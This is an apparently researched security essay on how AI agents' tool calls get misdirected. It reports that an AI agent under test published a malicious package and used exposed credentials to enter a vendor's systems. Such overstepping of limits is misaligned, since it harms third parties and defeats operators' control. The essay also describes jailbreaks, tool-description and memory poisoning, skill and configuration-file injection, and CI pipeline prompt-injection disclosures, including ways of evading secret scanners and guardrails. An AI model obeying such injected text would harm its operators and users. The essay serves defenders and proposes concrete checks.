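Claude questioned whether the operation was legitimate, asked for evidence of authorisation and declined to build certain tools. SC Media, a security news outlet, reported that Claude also flagged requests to delete logs and command histories, but that the attackers got past its guardrails by presenting the work as authorised security research. Gambit found that the initial jailbreak took only 40 minutes. Refusal training therefore covered some actions as well as text, but it depended on a claim about authorisation that the model could not reliably check.

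According to Express Computer's *AI attacks are no longer experimental*, the attackers also made the jailbreak last by putting instructions in a file that the coding agent reads at startup, so every later session began with those instructions. Attackers can also plant similar instructions in a file on someone else's machine. This is configuration-file injection, in which an outsider passes off a file as the operator's own. In the Mexican case, the attackers were the operator and the file was theirs, so they didn't need this deception.

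The amount stolen is less certain. Gambit's figure of 195 million identities is well above Mexico's population, so it can't be a count of living residents. SC Media says the country's tax authority and national electoral institute have both dismissed the reported breach. Accounts also differ on whether the attacker was a small group (Live Science) or a single person (Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026*).

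The evidence that someone used Claude in this way is stronger. Researchers recovered material from servers the attacker controlled, and a news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* says Anthropic investigated the claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. Check Point contrasts the case with an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, which independent researchers disputed because Anthropic published no technical traces they could check.

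OWASP included the breach in its round-up of incidents for the first quarter of 2026. According to Claw Times, a website that covered the round-up, OWASP classified the breach under excessive agency, sensitive information disclosure, and ASI02, "Tool Misuse and Exploitation". SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* also describes the breach from the round-up but gives no category, so Claw Times is the only source here for the classification.

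If that account is right, the tool misuse label has some merit. Claude Code is a legitimate product, and the attackers used its ability to run commands for a purpose that Anthropic prohibits. Someone who regards Anthropic as the deployer could reasonably call this tool abuse. MITRE's entry on invoking an agent's tools is also broad enough to suggest this reading.

But the label doesn't fit the definition used here, in which the deployer is whoever configures the agent and puts it to work. The attackers did both, and the agent did what they wanted. The incident is better described as a jailbreak followed by a cyberattack. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) similarly describes it as a hacker's use of an AI system to conduct an attack.

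"Excessive agency" fits no better, since these attackers chose the agent's permissions themselves and would not have wanted to reduce them. The defences that could have helped were Claude's refusals, Anthropic's monitoring of its accounts, and ordinary network security at the agencies. A company deciding whether its support agent is exposed to tool abuse should not count this case. OWASP cautions that the round-up is not exhaustive, which is another reason not to use its categories to estimate how common each kind of incident is.

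### The objection that tool abuse is only prompt injection

A sceptic could accept all these differences from jailbreaks and still argue that tool abuse is merely prompt injection with worse consequences. On this view, the same flaw lets an injected instruction make a chatbot write a rude poem or make an agent leak a token, and the only difference is what the model can access.

Research on the underlying weakness offers the sceptic some support. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, traces both indirect prompt injection and jailbreaking primarily to what it calls instruction boundary collapse, the failure to separate instructions from the data a system is processing. This explanation seems to fit jailbreaking less well, since a jailbreaker is a user whose messages the model is supposed to treat as instructions, but it suggests that the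 two attacks have much in common.

In a June 2026 note, Willison highlights a result from Ye and colleagues' research into role confusion. Rewording attack text to sound less like the role it was imitating reduced average attack success in their dataset from 61% to 10%, although a person would have read both versions as meaning the same thing. A weakness like this is in the model and does not result from how its tools are arranged.

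However, tool abuse can happen without injection. The coding assistant that deleted a whole drive had not read an attacker's instructions. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*, produced in partnership with OWASP, describes a more elaborate case from a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Its account of the test includes no outside attacker. The agent found setup instructions that referred to a nonexistent software package, and it published a malicious package to the public PyPI registry. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The agent then used credentials that one of them exposed to enter a security vendor's infrastructure, which goes beyond tool abuse into unauthorised access.

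Function hijacking is another difficult case for the sceptic. Belkhiter and colleagues class it as an adversarial perturbation, an input optimised to push the model towards a certain output, rather than as prompt injection. The string doesn't have to contain a readable instruction, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands might find nothing.

Even when there is an injection, the decisive fault is often in the harness. Meged told Help Net Security that in every case he found, "prompt injection was just the delivery mechanism". The vulnerabilities were in the harness's rules for what to trust. The harness approved a command because the command only read data, then published the output by default. Each step was defensible, but together they exposed a secret. Meged builds offensive testing tools for a living, so he has an interest in publicizing such flaws, but the bug-report example supports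 his reasoning. With the same model and the same malicious report, a harness that kept its output private would not have leaked the token to the stranger.

Xu and colleagues' survey also attributes failures in tool calling to a different primary mechanism from prompt injection, and lists instruction boundary collapse only as a factor that can make them worse. According to SC Media's summary, OWASP's first-quarter round-up likewise attributes many of the risks to misconfiguration, excessive permissions and design flaws.

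The sceptic is still right that the model's susceptibility matters. In the bug-report case, the harness's fault might have stayed dormant for years if the model had ignored the stranger's commands. An operator can fix that fault, but a model that remains easy to mislead may be tricked into triggering another that nobody has noticed.

Some tool abuse stays within every limit that a harness could sensibly enforce. Suppose a shop lets its support agent refund up to £50 without approval, and a customer's message tricks the agent into refunding a £30 order that arrived in perfect condition. The tool is permitted, the amount is within the limit and the order is real, so no rule in the harness blocks the refund. Preventing the loss depends on the judgement of the model or a human reviewer.

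## Where a tool call can be misdirected

No rule in the harness would have blocked the £30 refund, but most misdirected calls differ from legitimate ones in some way that software or a reviewer could notice. The difference depends on the stage at which the attacker interferes.

| Stage | What the attacker must control | What the operator would see | A check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
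| Name and description | The text that a tool presents to the model | An extra call that looks like a routine step | Comparing the description with an approved copy and with the tool's code |
| Choice of tool | A tool's description, or other text the agent reads | A valid call that doesn't fit the request | Comparing the call with what the user asked for |
| Arguments | The notes on a tool's input fields, or other text the agent reads | The right tool with the wrong recipient, amount or attachment | Limits on the values and data each tool may receive |
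| Execution | The tool's code | The expected result, with side effects elsewhere | Reviewing the code before installation and isolating the tool while it runs |
| Returned output | What a tool sends back | Longer results, more calls and a growing bill | Limits on size, growth, repeated calls and spending |
| Storage | Something the agent saves | A strange choice in a later, unrelated session | Reviewing what enters memory and recording where it came from |

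### The name and description

The harness gives the model a description of every available tool, including those the user's task doesn't need. In tool-description poisoning, an attacker writes one or more of these descriptions to steer the model. The attacker has to either supply a tool that the operator connects or break into the server that supplies one.

In *Blue Teaming Function-Calling Agents*, Dolcetti, Zizzo and Maffeis (2026) gave four small open models 172 tasks that each required one call to the right function. They then added a harmful function to the list and appended to every tool's description an instruction to call the harmful one instead. The attack succeeded in 95% of tasks on Qwen3 8B, 51% on Granite 3.3, 23% on Llama 3.2 and 12% on Granite 3.2. When a similar instruction was in the user's request, Granite 3.3 never followed it, but Granite 3.2 followed it in 56% of tasks.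 A model's resistance to injection in one place therefore does not reliably predict its resistance in another.

WebMCP is a protocol that lets a website offer tools directly to an agent in the browser. Web pages often load scripts from other companies, such as advertising networks, and a malicious script could add its own tool. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested this attack on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in four tasks, including emailing a sales report and checking out a shopping cart. An attack counted as successful if the agent called the added tool and the tool sent task data to the attacker.

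The agents never called an added tool that had a neutral name and description. When the description presented the tool as a required step, the attack succeeded in 59% of runs on average, ranging from 38% on Claude to 78% on GPT-5.4. The agents still finished 81% of the tasks, so the managers would usually get their sales report, and the only sign of the attack would be an extra call in the log.

Lee and colleagues also report an average of 39% for a tool with a plausible business name, which they attribute to the name alone. But elsewhere they write that the tool in this condition also had a description, which warned that later steps may go wrong without it. In a separate test of individual fields, GPT-5.4 and Claude never called a tool with a suggestive name when the only other persuasive text was in the notes on its input fields. The name probably matters, but 39% is not a reliable estimate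 of its effect.

Their results for the "read-only" label, which is meant to mark tools that change nothing, are even less consistent. Adding the label alone produced a success rate of 87% in the field test but 6% in the main experiment. The tools had different names in the two tests, and every model's rate in the field test is a multiple of 20%, which suggests very few runs. Regardless of how the label affects models, a harness shouldn't rely on it when deciding which calls can skip approval, because the tool's author sets it.

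The best defence in Dolcetti and colleagues' tests replaced the supplied tool descriptions with new ones, which a model specialised in code wrote from each tool's code alone. Description poisoning then never succeeded, and accuracy changed little for most models. This defence can't work for a remote service whose code the operator never sees. The researchers also added a secret-key signature to every legitimate tool's name and rejected calls without one. This caught every successful attempt to call the planted function, but Llama 3.2 often failed to copy the signatures, so its legitimate calls failed too. A guard model that inspected the tools detected all the poisoned ones but also flagged a great many clean ones.

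An operator can save a copy of each tool's description at approval and block the tool if the description later changes. Lee and colleagues recommend a similar check for WebMCP, where tools can change in the middle of a task, but they didn't test it.

### The choice of tool

An attacker can also make the model choose a legitimate tool when the task calls for a different one. The function hijacking attack of Belkhiter and colleagues does this with a string of about 60 tokens in one tool's description, roughly 5% of the model's input on average. They chose the description because no other software depends on it, so altering it causes no fault that might alert a developer.

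When the researchers prepared a separate string for each of 200 tasks, the five models called the attacker's function in 70% to 100% of them. In 65% to 92% of the tasks, the call also had valid arguments. A harness that only checks whether a call matches the tool's schema would let those calls through. To hijack models that reason before acting, the string had to make them skip the reasoning, so an operator who logs reasoning might notice a call made without any.

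Preparing such a string requires access to a model's internals, but an attacker who can add a tool has an easier method. Belkhiter and colleagues had a larger model write a plausible function for a given query and added it to the tool list. When the query was rephrased, the target model called the added function in 68% to 86% of attempts, and this method beat the optimised strings in four of five comparisons. A real attacker would have to guess roughly what users will ask, which seems easy if the target is a support agent that mostly handles refunds and deliveries.

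If an attacker replaces a tool, the model can't choose the real one. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a script that registered a fake tool under the expected name before the real one loaded succeeded in every run. Replacing the real tool just before its first use succeeded in 94% of runs. Fewer than one in five tasks then finished normally, but only because the fakes didn't imitate the real tools' results, and a careful attacker's fakes would. Both replacements succeeded every time against two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Better models are unlikely to help much, because a model can't tell a convincing fake from the original.

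The harness can solve this problem by tying each name to the source that registered it. In a simulation, Lee and colleagues rejected any later registration of the same name from a different source, and the success rate of both attacks fell to 0%. If a fake could register first, however, the harness would also need a way to identify the correct source.

Hijacked calls to genuine tools are harder to stop because the harness has to check whether the call fits the request. Dolcetti and colleagues tried a guard model for this, and it flagged 11% to 13% of calls when there was no attack. An operator could hardly interrupt an agent that often, but might accept the false alarms for a few tools, such as those that send money.

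### The arguments

Sometimes the agent is right to call a tool, and the attacker only needs to change the call's arguments. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to email the quarterly figures to the accountant, and a message from an attacker in the inbox claims the accountant has a new address. If the assistant believed the message, it would call the expected tool at the expected moment but send the figures to the attacker. A schema check would pass the call because the attacker's address is a valid email address.

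An attacker who supplies the tool can also use the notes on its input fields. Lee and colleagues added notes that encouraged the agent to include sensitive information from the conversation. Gemini called the tool and leaked data in every run, while GPT-5.4 and Claude never did. This result comes from the same small field test, but it suggests that operators should read the notes on each field as closely as the main description.

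At this stage, the useful checks are on the values passed to the tool. A harness can compare a recipient with the customer's record, cap an amount, or refuse to pass certain data to an outside tool. Lee and colleagues tested restrictions on which fields third-party tools could receive. These restrictions reduced the success rate of their three description-based attacks from between 36% and 61% of runs to zero. The agents still called the malicious tool in most attempts, but no data reached the attacker, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. The defence worked without the model detecting the deception. Restricting fields is harder when an outside tool needs sensitive data to do its job, as a payment service does.

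### The code that runs

Even a well-chosen call with the right arguments can do harm if the tool's code is malicious. The attacker has to get someone to install the tool and get the agent to call it. According to *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), such a tool normally can't see the user's request or the agent's earlier steps unless the agent passes them as arguments. But it inherits the agent's access to files, which often includes the agent's memory and stored passwords.

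Hu and colleagues list 13 harmful behaviours and group them by the security property they violate. To test scanners, they had coding models generate 100 malicious tools for each behaviour. For each group, the last column of the table gives the share of these tools that six scanners together missed, from the easiest behaviour to detect to the hardest.

| Property | Harmful behaviours | Share missed |
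|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Sending the conversation to an attacker; saving it to a file for later theft; sending out stored files; searching for credentials; using stolen credentials | 0–67% |
| Integrity | Planting false records in the agent's memory or knowledge base; deleting files; deleting database records; downloading an outside program | 2–39% |
| Availability | Monopolising the main processor; monopolising the graphics processor; delaying the response; encrypting files | 8–85% |

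VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs, missed nearly everything. The combined scanners caught more, but they also flagged about two-thirds of 1,147 real tool repositories that the researchers treated as harmless.

Individual scanners can still be useful for detecting particular behaviours. Cisco's MCP Scanner flagged fewer than 2% of the harmless repositories in every category. It caught 93% to 99% of the standalone tools that sent data to a remote server, misused credentials or downloaded a program, but a smaller share when the researchers hid the same code inside real tools. It found few or none of the standalone tools that deleted data, planted false records or slowed the agent down, so a clean result gives almost no assurance that a tool doesn't do these things.

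Watching a tool's results wouldn't help much in detecting malicious code. Researchers inserted such code into real tools and ran 130 of them, and every one still did its advertised job. The harm would show only in side effects, such as a changed file or a connection to an unfamiliar server. An operator can prevent the worst of it by running the tool without access to passwords or the open internet, even if scanners have missed the code.

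### Skills, which bring their own instructions

A skill is a folder of instructions, and often scripts, that an agent can use for a specialised job such as making presentations. The harness puts the skill's name, location and short description in the system prompt, and the agent opens the full instructions when they seem relevant. *SkillJect* (2026) compares skills to software plug-ins because agents often load them as trusted extensions. It also reports that earlier surveys found widespread weaknesses in public skill collections. Configuration-file injection is a related attack, but it doesn't depend on anyone choosing to install the file.

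*Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 202 pairings of a malicious instruction with a user's task, across 23 skills. In one example, a presentation skill contains a line telling the agent to back up each edited file to a central server, which belongs to the attacker. Many defences against injection look for instructions inside data, but they don't work here because a skill consists of instructions. A real company might also want its presentations backed up, so the line isn't suspicious in itself.

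The researchers removed this ambiguity by adding a policy to the system prompt that either approved or forbade the action, so an agent that took a forbidden action had clearly failed. They report attack success rates of up to 80% with frontier models. For the most blatantly harmful instructions, such as encrypting the user's files and deleting the originals, they made five attempts, varying the skill, the task and the position in the file. On most models, more than half of these instructions succeeded at least once. An attacker who publishes several versions of a skill would therefore have better odds than a test of one version suggests.

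Operators should have someone read a skill in full before installing it, although few users will do this and many lack the expertise. In the backup example, a rule in the harness that limits uploads to known servers would be more dependable than a written policy, which the agents sometimes broke.

### The returned output and the bill

A tool's output can carry an indirect prompt injection, but it can also cost the operator money without changing the task. The harness resends earlier results to the model in every cycle, so the operator pays for the same text each time. In a denial-of-wallet attack, a compromised tool returns long but plausible results with a suggested next step, which keeps the session going and increases the bill.

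*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) gives a formula for the total input when every result has the same length. If P is the initial input, T is the length of each result and N is the number of model calls, the total is N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T. Suppose the initial input is 2,000 tokens and each result adds 1,000. Five calls would use 20,000 input tokens, but 50 calls would use 1,325,000, about 66 times as many.

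The researchers ran 243 sessions on six families of mostly older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. At list prices, the most expensive attack session cost $3.40, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive normal one, and 51 of the 69 priced attack sessions exceeded $0.10. In one session, the total input was 14,293 times that of the first call. This ratio is high partly because each session opened with a request of only 2 to 10 tokens, so the dollar figures are more useful. At $3.40 each, 10,000 attack sessions would cost $34,000.

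Deleting old results saves money but can cause tasks to fail. On tasks that depended on earlier results, agents succeeded in 2 of 12 cases when the harness deleted those results. When the harness replaced them with short factual summaries, agents succeeded in 10 of 12 cases with one model provider and 11 of 12 with another. In a separate set of tasks, sessions cost 21% to 36% more on average when the harness kept the full text than when it deleted or summarised it.

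Zhang and colleagues also propose four limits, which the harness checks before each new call to the model: the size of the input, how fast it grows, the number of tool calls and the total cost. The limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks that the researchers replayed, at each of three settings. The growth limit, which usually acted first, stopped only 2 of 1,050 normal runs at the middle setting. Replayed attacks can't adapt, so the researchers also built sequences to stay under the growth limit. The other limits stopped those at a cost of about $0.10. The harness should apply the limits to the whole session, because an attacker can spread the calls over several tools.

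A fixed spending cap can stop an agent before it finishes a legitimate task. An agent completed 13 of 24 long tasks with a cap of $0.10, and 22 when the harness released more money after verifying progress. An operator who sets a cap should test it on the longest legitimate tasks first.

The researchers also scanned 3,830 public repositories for MCP servers and related communication software. Only 71 showed any sign of such safeguards, and none had all four kinds. Operators therefore can't count on a server's author to protect their budget, though harnesses may still have these safeguards.

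### What the agent stores for later

Many agents save preferences and summaries between sessions. An attacker who gets a false preference into this memory can misdirect tool calls long after the conversation has ended. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Storage to Steering* with GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They took 36 real tools from each of two agent frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and paired each with a safe and a risky version. They then got the agent to store a preference for the risky one, cleared the conversation and gave it an ordinary task.

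The agents chose the risky version in 97% to 100% of tasks, but never did so with an empty memory or a harmless one. Labelling the risky tool as harmful made no difference in the tests on LangChain. When the false memory concerned the order of steps, the agents broke a required sequence in 53% to 69% of tasks. For instance, an agent might transfer money before running the required audit.

In these tests, the attacker needed only ordinary conversation with the agent. That is a realistic threat when many people share one memory. If each user has a separate memory, an outsider would have to get the agent to save something from an email or web page, which may be harder. Summarising conversations before saving them also helped, since only 61% to 64% of the malicious preferences survived, though those that did still worked every time.

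Agents that were told to stop using the risky tool returned to it as soon as a later task brought back the stored preference, so the operator has to find and delete that record. Another defense was to keep the operator's rules and the users' preferences in separate stores and instruct the agent that the rules take priority. This cut the attack's success rate to 3% for Claude on LangChain but left it at 100% for Gemini on LlamaIndex. If a tool should never run, the harness has to block it, regardless of what is in the agent's memory.

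### Harmful chains of permitted calls

Tool calls can do harm together even when the checks at each stage all pass. For example, a support agent might be allowed to search customer accounts, build reports and send messages, all normal parts of its job. A stranger opens a ticket, claims to be investigating a billing fault and asks for a list of the affected customers. The agent searches the accounts, puts the names and addresses in a report and sends it to the stranger.

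A rule could limit the agent's search to the account linked to the ticket. The agent could still build and send a report, but it would contain only the customer's own details. A rule that the agent may write only to the person who opened the ticket wouldn't help, because that person is the attacker.

Reviewing tools one at a time is likely to miss such chains. Suppose the support agent has twelve tools. Even without repeating a tool, it can call them in 132 two-step sequences and 1,320 three-step sequences. Nobody is likely to review them all, and real chains can be longer.

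There is little direct evidence of how often permitted calls combine to cause harm. The closest experiment is the one in which false memories changed the order of steps. A list of approved tools wouldn't have caught the reordering. Lee and colleagues' sales-report task has the same structure as the support example, with tools to get the data, write the report and send the email, but their attack added a malicious tool to the chain.

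### Labelling tools to find the dangerous paths

An operator can make the review manageable by labelling each tool by what it makes possible. Three labels are enough for a first pass: "reads private data", "reads untrusted content" and "sends data out or changes something". They correspond to Willison's lethal trifecta, except that the third also covers harmful changes, such as deletions and refunds. The table shows the labels for the support agent's twelve tools.

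| Tool | Reads private data | Reads untrusted content | Sends data out or changes something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a ticket | Yes | Yes | No |
| Search customer accounts | Yes | Yes, if customers can fill in free-text fields | No |
| View an order | Yes | No | No |
| Fetch a web page | No | Yes | Yes, because the web address can carry data |
| Send a message | No | No | Yes |
| Issue a refund | No | No | Yes |
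| Change an account's email address | No | No | Yes |
| Save a note for later sessions | No | No | Yes |
| Build a report; translate text; search help articles; check stock | No | No | No |

The operator then looks for paths from untrusted content to a tool that can send data or make changes, as when text in a ticket leads the agent to issue a refund. Three of the tools read untrusted content and five can send data or make changes, so the operator has 15 combinations to examine instead of 144 pairs.

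The other kind of path leads from private data to an outsider, with untrusted text entering before the data leaves. Every session starts with a ticket, so untrusted text is always present. Three tools read private data, and two others, the message tool and the web fetcher, can send it outside the company. That makes six routes for theft, or nine if other customers' sessions can read the saved notes.

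Adding any of the four unlabeled tools along these paths doesn't make them safer. A report built from private data is still private, and so is a translation of it. The operator therefore doesn't need to review longer chains separately, because adding a harmless step in the middle doesn't change where the path starts or ends.

Labels should reflect the worst that a tool could do with any arguments it accepts. A message tool that can write to any address should be labeled as sending data out, even if staff normally use it to contact colleagues. The operator should also label text that reaches the model without a tool call, such as the ticket that starts a session or notes that the harness loads from memory. A path can run across two sessions if, for example, the agent saves a stranger's instruction on Monday and follows it on Tuesday while handling someone else's account.

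Labels based on a tool's description are unreliable when an outsider wrote the tool, since its code may do something else. The operator should label such a tool by what it can reach while running. A translation tool from an unknown author that has access to the customer files and the internet should have the labels "reads private data" and "sends data out", even if it appears to only translate text.

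Removing one tool, or narrowing what it can do, may be enough to break a path the operator has found. Limiting account searches, order views and ticket reading to the customer who opened the ticket would make all six routes for theft much less serious, because the agent could no longer reach other customers' data. Refunds would still need a separate limit. The operator should repeat the exercise whenever the tools change. A thirteenth tool would add 24 ordered pairs to the original 132, but the operator would only need to add one row to the table.

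## Checking agents in build and review pipelines

An agent in a CI pipeline often fits all three labels because it reads issues and pull requests from strangers, runs on a machine that holds credentials, and can post comments or change code. Strangers can also decide when it runs.

Most published attacks of this kind target GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service. Maintainers configure it with workflows, files that list jobs and the events that start them. According to Microsoft, the runner may receive a repository token, cloud credentials, package-publishing tokens and keys for outside services, depending on the workflow.

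*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) counted the GitHub workflow files that refer to the three main agents. In September 2026, there were about 30,300 for Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 for OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 for Google's Gemini CLI Action. These counts don't show how many repositories are at risk, because by default the Anthropic and OpenAI agents run only for people who can already change the code. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee Security, which attacked all three agents in 2026, found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories. The total could be much higher, since outsiders can't search private repositories.

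### Attacks that need no coding mistake

Attacks on CI are older than agents. Script injection is possible when a workflow inserts an issue's title directly into a shell command. A stranger can then write a title that contains shell syntax, and the runner will execute part of it. The workflow's author can prevent this by passing the title in an environment variable, so that the shell treats it as data.

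Google took this precaution in the workflow that sorted issues for its own Gemini CLI repository. But Daelman showed in *PromptPwnd* that a stranger could control the agent anyway, because the model still received the text. An agent that sorts issues has to read them, so the risk remains even if every line of the workflow is correct.

Keeping untrusted text out of an agent's prompt makes little difference if the agent then fetches it with a tool. Daelman reported in December 2025 that when strangers could start a Claude Code Action job, an attacker could almost always extract a privileged repository token, even if Claude fetched the text itself.

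### Triggers, and who can start a job

Outsiders usually propose changes from a fork, which is a copy of the repository under their own account. A job may use secrets, which are credentials that maintainers store on GitHub for their workflows. The trigger determines whether an outsider's contribution can start a job that has access to secrets.

| Trigger | What starts the job | Can the job use secrets? |
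|---|---|---|
| `pull_request` | Someone opens or updates a pull request | Not if it comes from a fork |
| `pull_request_target` | The same | Yes |
| `issues` and `issue_comment` | Someone opens an issue or writes a comment | Yes |

The standard advice is to use `pull_request`, so that a stranger's code never runs with elevated privileges. But an agent usually needs a secret, the provider's API key, to call its model. Isbarov and colleagues describe `pull_request_target` as the natural choice for maintainers who want fully automatic review of outside contributions. Even `pull_request` protects less than it used to, because the job still has a repository token and a stranger can still influence the agent's verdict on the code.

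By default, Claude Code Action and Codex Action also check that the person who triggered the job has write access to the repository, and run only if they do. Maintainers who want an agent to sort strangers' issues have to turn this check off, with `allowed_non_write_users: "*"` for Claude or `allow-users: "*"` for Codex. In its documentation, Anthropic labels the Claude setting risky and recommends it only for jobs with extremely limited permissions. Yet according to *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026), Anthropic's own example workflow for sorting issues used the setting, and many repositories inherited the problem.

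RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, also found a way around the check. The check approved every GitHub App, a type of automated account, regardless of its permissions. Anyone can create an app and use it to open issues on any public repository. Anthropic fixed the flaw in January 2026, four days after he reported it.

Permissions that look limited can also be enough for a serious attack. An agent with permission to write to issues can edit other people's issues as well as label them. RyotaK described how a stranger could steal a token with this permission from an issue-sorting job, wait for a maintainer to post a request to Claude, and change the request before Claude read it. Claude would then have treated the stranger's text as the maintainer's. Anthropic has changed the action to ignore issues and comments edited after the workflow starts.

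### How a stranger's file becomes the operator's instructions

Coding agents read standing instructions from files in the repository, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, AGENTS.md for Codex and GEMINI.md for Gemini CLI. A project might use such a file to explain how to run its tests. The harness presents the file to the model as the operator's instructions, which is reasonable as long as the maintainers wrote it.

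In configuration-file injection, an attacker adds or changes one of these files in a fork and opens a pull request. The job's checkout step copies the proposed version of the repository, including the attacker's file, to the runner. The agent's software finds and loads this file before the agent looks at the proposed changes. The attacker's text therefore has the same status as the maintainers' instructions during the review, even though nobody has merged the pull request.

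Training a model to distrust pull request descriptions doesn't solve this problem, because the harness mislabels the text before the model sees it. Isbarov and colleagues found that seven of nine models obeyed instructions in such a file, although six of the nine refused every equivalent instruction in a pull request or issue.

An attacker may want to corrupt the agent's review rather than steal a secret. Suppose a pull request weakens a security check and adds a file telling the agent that a separate team handles security code. The agent might then approve the change without mentioning the flaw. Restricting the agent's tools wouldn't prevent this, because the attack only requires the agent to omit the flaw from its review.

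Maintainers can delete instruction files from the checkout before the agent starts, but they have to know which files to delete, and the agent then can't review legitimate changes to them. Isbarov and colleagues point out that Gemini CLI loads custom commands from another type of file and Claude Code Action supports custom tools written in code. They didn't test these routes, but a filter that removes only Markdown files would miss them. If the harness allows it, loading instructions only from a branch maintainers control would be safer than trying to list every dangerous file.

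### Four disclosures, December 2025 to July 2026

Daelman's employer, Aikido Security, disclosed PromptPwnd in December 2025. The attack started with an issue in the Gemini CLI repository, where hidden text imitated the project's instruction file. The agent held keys for Gemini and Google Cloud and a repository token that could write to issues and pull requests. It could run only a few commands, but one edited issues, so it could publish the keys in the issue's text. Daelman tested the attack on a private copy with test credentials, and Google fixed the flaw within four days. Aikido, which sells a scanner that finds vulnerable workflows, claims that the pattern affects at least five Fortune 500 companies. That appears to refer to vulnerable workflows, not thefts.

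In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University, Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong, disclosed an attack they called Comment and Control. It used GitHub to deliver the instructions and send out the stolen data, so the attacker needed no server. The table combines accounts from SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* and Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*.

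| Agent | Entry point | Credentials taken | Way out | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | Anthropic API key and repository token | A comment presenting them as security findings | Anthropic rated the flaw critical, blocked one command and paid $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | Title and comments of an issue | Gemini API key | A comment on the issue | Google added protective instructions to the system prompt and paid $1,337 |
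| GitHub Copilot Agent | Invisible comment inside an issue | Four, including the repository token | Code pushed to the repository | GitHub called it a known architectural limitation and paid $500 |

Under GitHub's trigger rules, an outsider could have taken the Anthropic key only from a repository that ran the review with secrets available, for instance under `pull_request_target`. The Copilot attack needed a person to assign the issue to the agent. GitHub had removed sensitive variables from the environment of Copilot's shell, but the program that launched the shell still held them. GitHub also scanned output for secrets, but the attackers had Copilot encode the credentials so that the scanner wouldn't recognise them. The network firewall permitted code pushes.

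Guan objected that two of the vendors had left their agents with unnecessary tools. He told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle with different wording, though he had not attempted a full bypass of the fix. None of the three companies published an advisory or assigned the flaw a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. People using older versions may therefore not have known they needed to update.

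In June 2026, Microsoft described a gap in how Claude Code Action isolated its tools. When strangers could start a job, the action ran shell commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment with the secrets removed. But its file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox, in the agent's main process. Text in an issue or comment could therefore lead the agent to use this seemingly harmless tool to read the Anthropic API key, and possibly other credentials.

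Microsoft's researchers disguised their request for the key as a compliance review and had Claude alter the key before printing it. Neither Claude's refusal training nor GitHub's secret scanner stopped them. Depending on the workflow, the key could leave through a web request, a comment or the job's log. An attacker can see which of these is available by reading the workflow file, which is public in a public repository. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, and by 5 May Anthropic had blocked the tool from reading the relevant system files.

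GitHub's Agentic Workflows let maintainers describe a job in plain language and have an agent carry it out. In July 2026, Levi reported in *GitLost* an attack that involved no stolen credential. The target was a workflow Noma Security had examined, whose agent could read an organisation's private repositories and comment on public issues. An issue posing as a request from a sales executive led the agent to copy a file from a private repository into a public comment. The test seems to have used Noma's own repositories. GitHub had guardrails against this kind of leak, but Levi got past them with a small change in wording.

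A month earlier, Microsoft had recommended the design of GitHub's Agentic Workflows as a defence against the theft of secrets. Both findings can be true, because a harness can keep credentials away from an agent and still let it publish any document it can read. In March 2026, GitHub had also announced plans for more narrowly scoped secrets and a firewall for outgoing traffic, according to Techzine. Neither measure would be likely to stop the GitLost attack, which exposed an ordinary file in a comment on GitHub itself. Restricting the agent to the repository where the issue arrived would have stopped it.

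### Novee's findings and the moving boundary

Elad Meged of Novee Security disclosed his attacks on the three vendors' own repositories in late July 2026 and demonstrated them at the Black Hat security conference in August. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that he used default configurations, so the vendors could not blame a customer's settings. "Default" probably refers to the workflows that vendors ship, since Claude Code Action itself excludes strangers unless a maintainer changes the setting.

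Meged found three flaws in Claude Code Action, the second and third after Anthropic had patched the one before. The action ran 23 checks for injected shell commands, but the checks treated one command's option as harmless text when it could name a program to run. This let an attacker run any code on the runner. After Anthropic removed shell access, Meged extracted secrets using read commands that the harness approved automatically. In the third attack, the agent requested files from a Hugging Face repository he controlled, and he recovered the secret from the public download counts.

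Meged told Help Net Security that the final method needed no connection to an attacker's server and left nothing in the logs. He said that each patch changed what counted as safe, which showed him where to look next. He defended Anthropic's fixes, saying that they weren't lazy and that each one closed the hole he had reported. He criticized bug bounties instead, because they reward researchers for individual flaws and can make a problem seem solved when the underlying weakness remains.

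In Google's case, the harness did not enforce a restriction the operator had set, and a command the agent launched could read secrets from its parent process. Google rated the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity and changed Gemini CLI's rules for what to trust when nobody is present to approve its actions. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* lists Gemini CLI before version 0.39.1 and its GitHub action before version 0.1.22 as affected.

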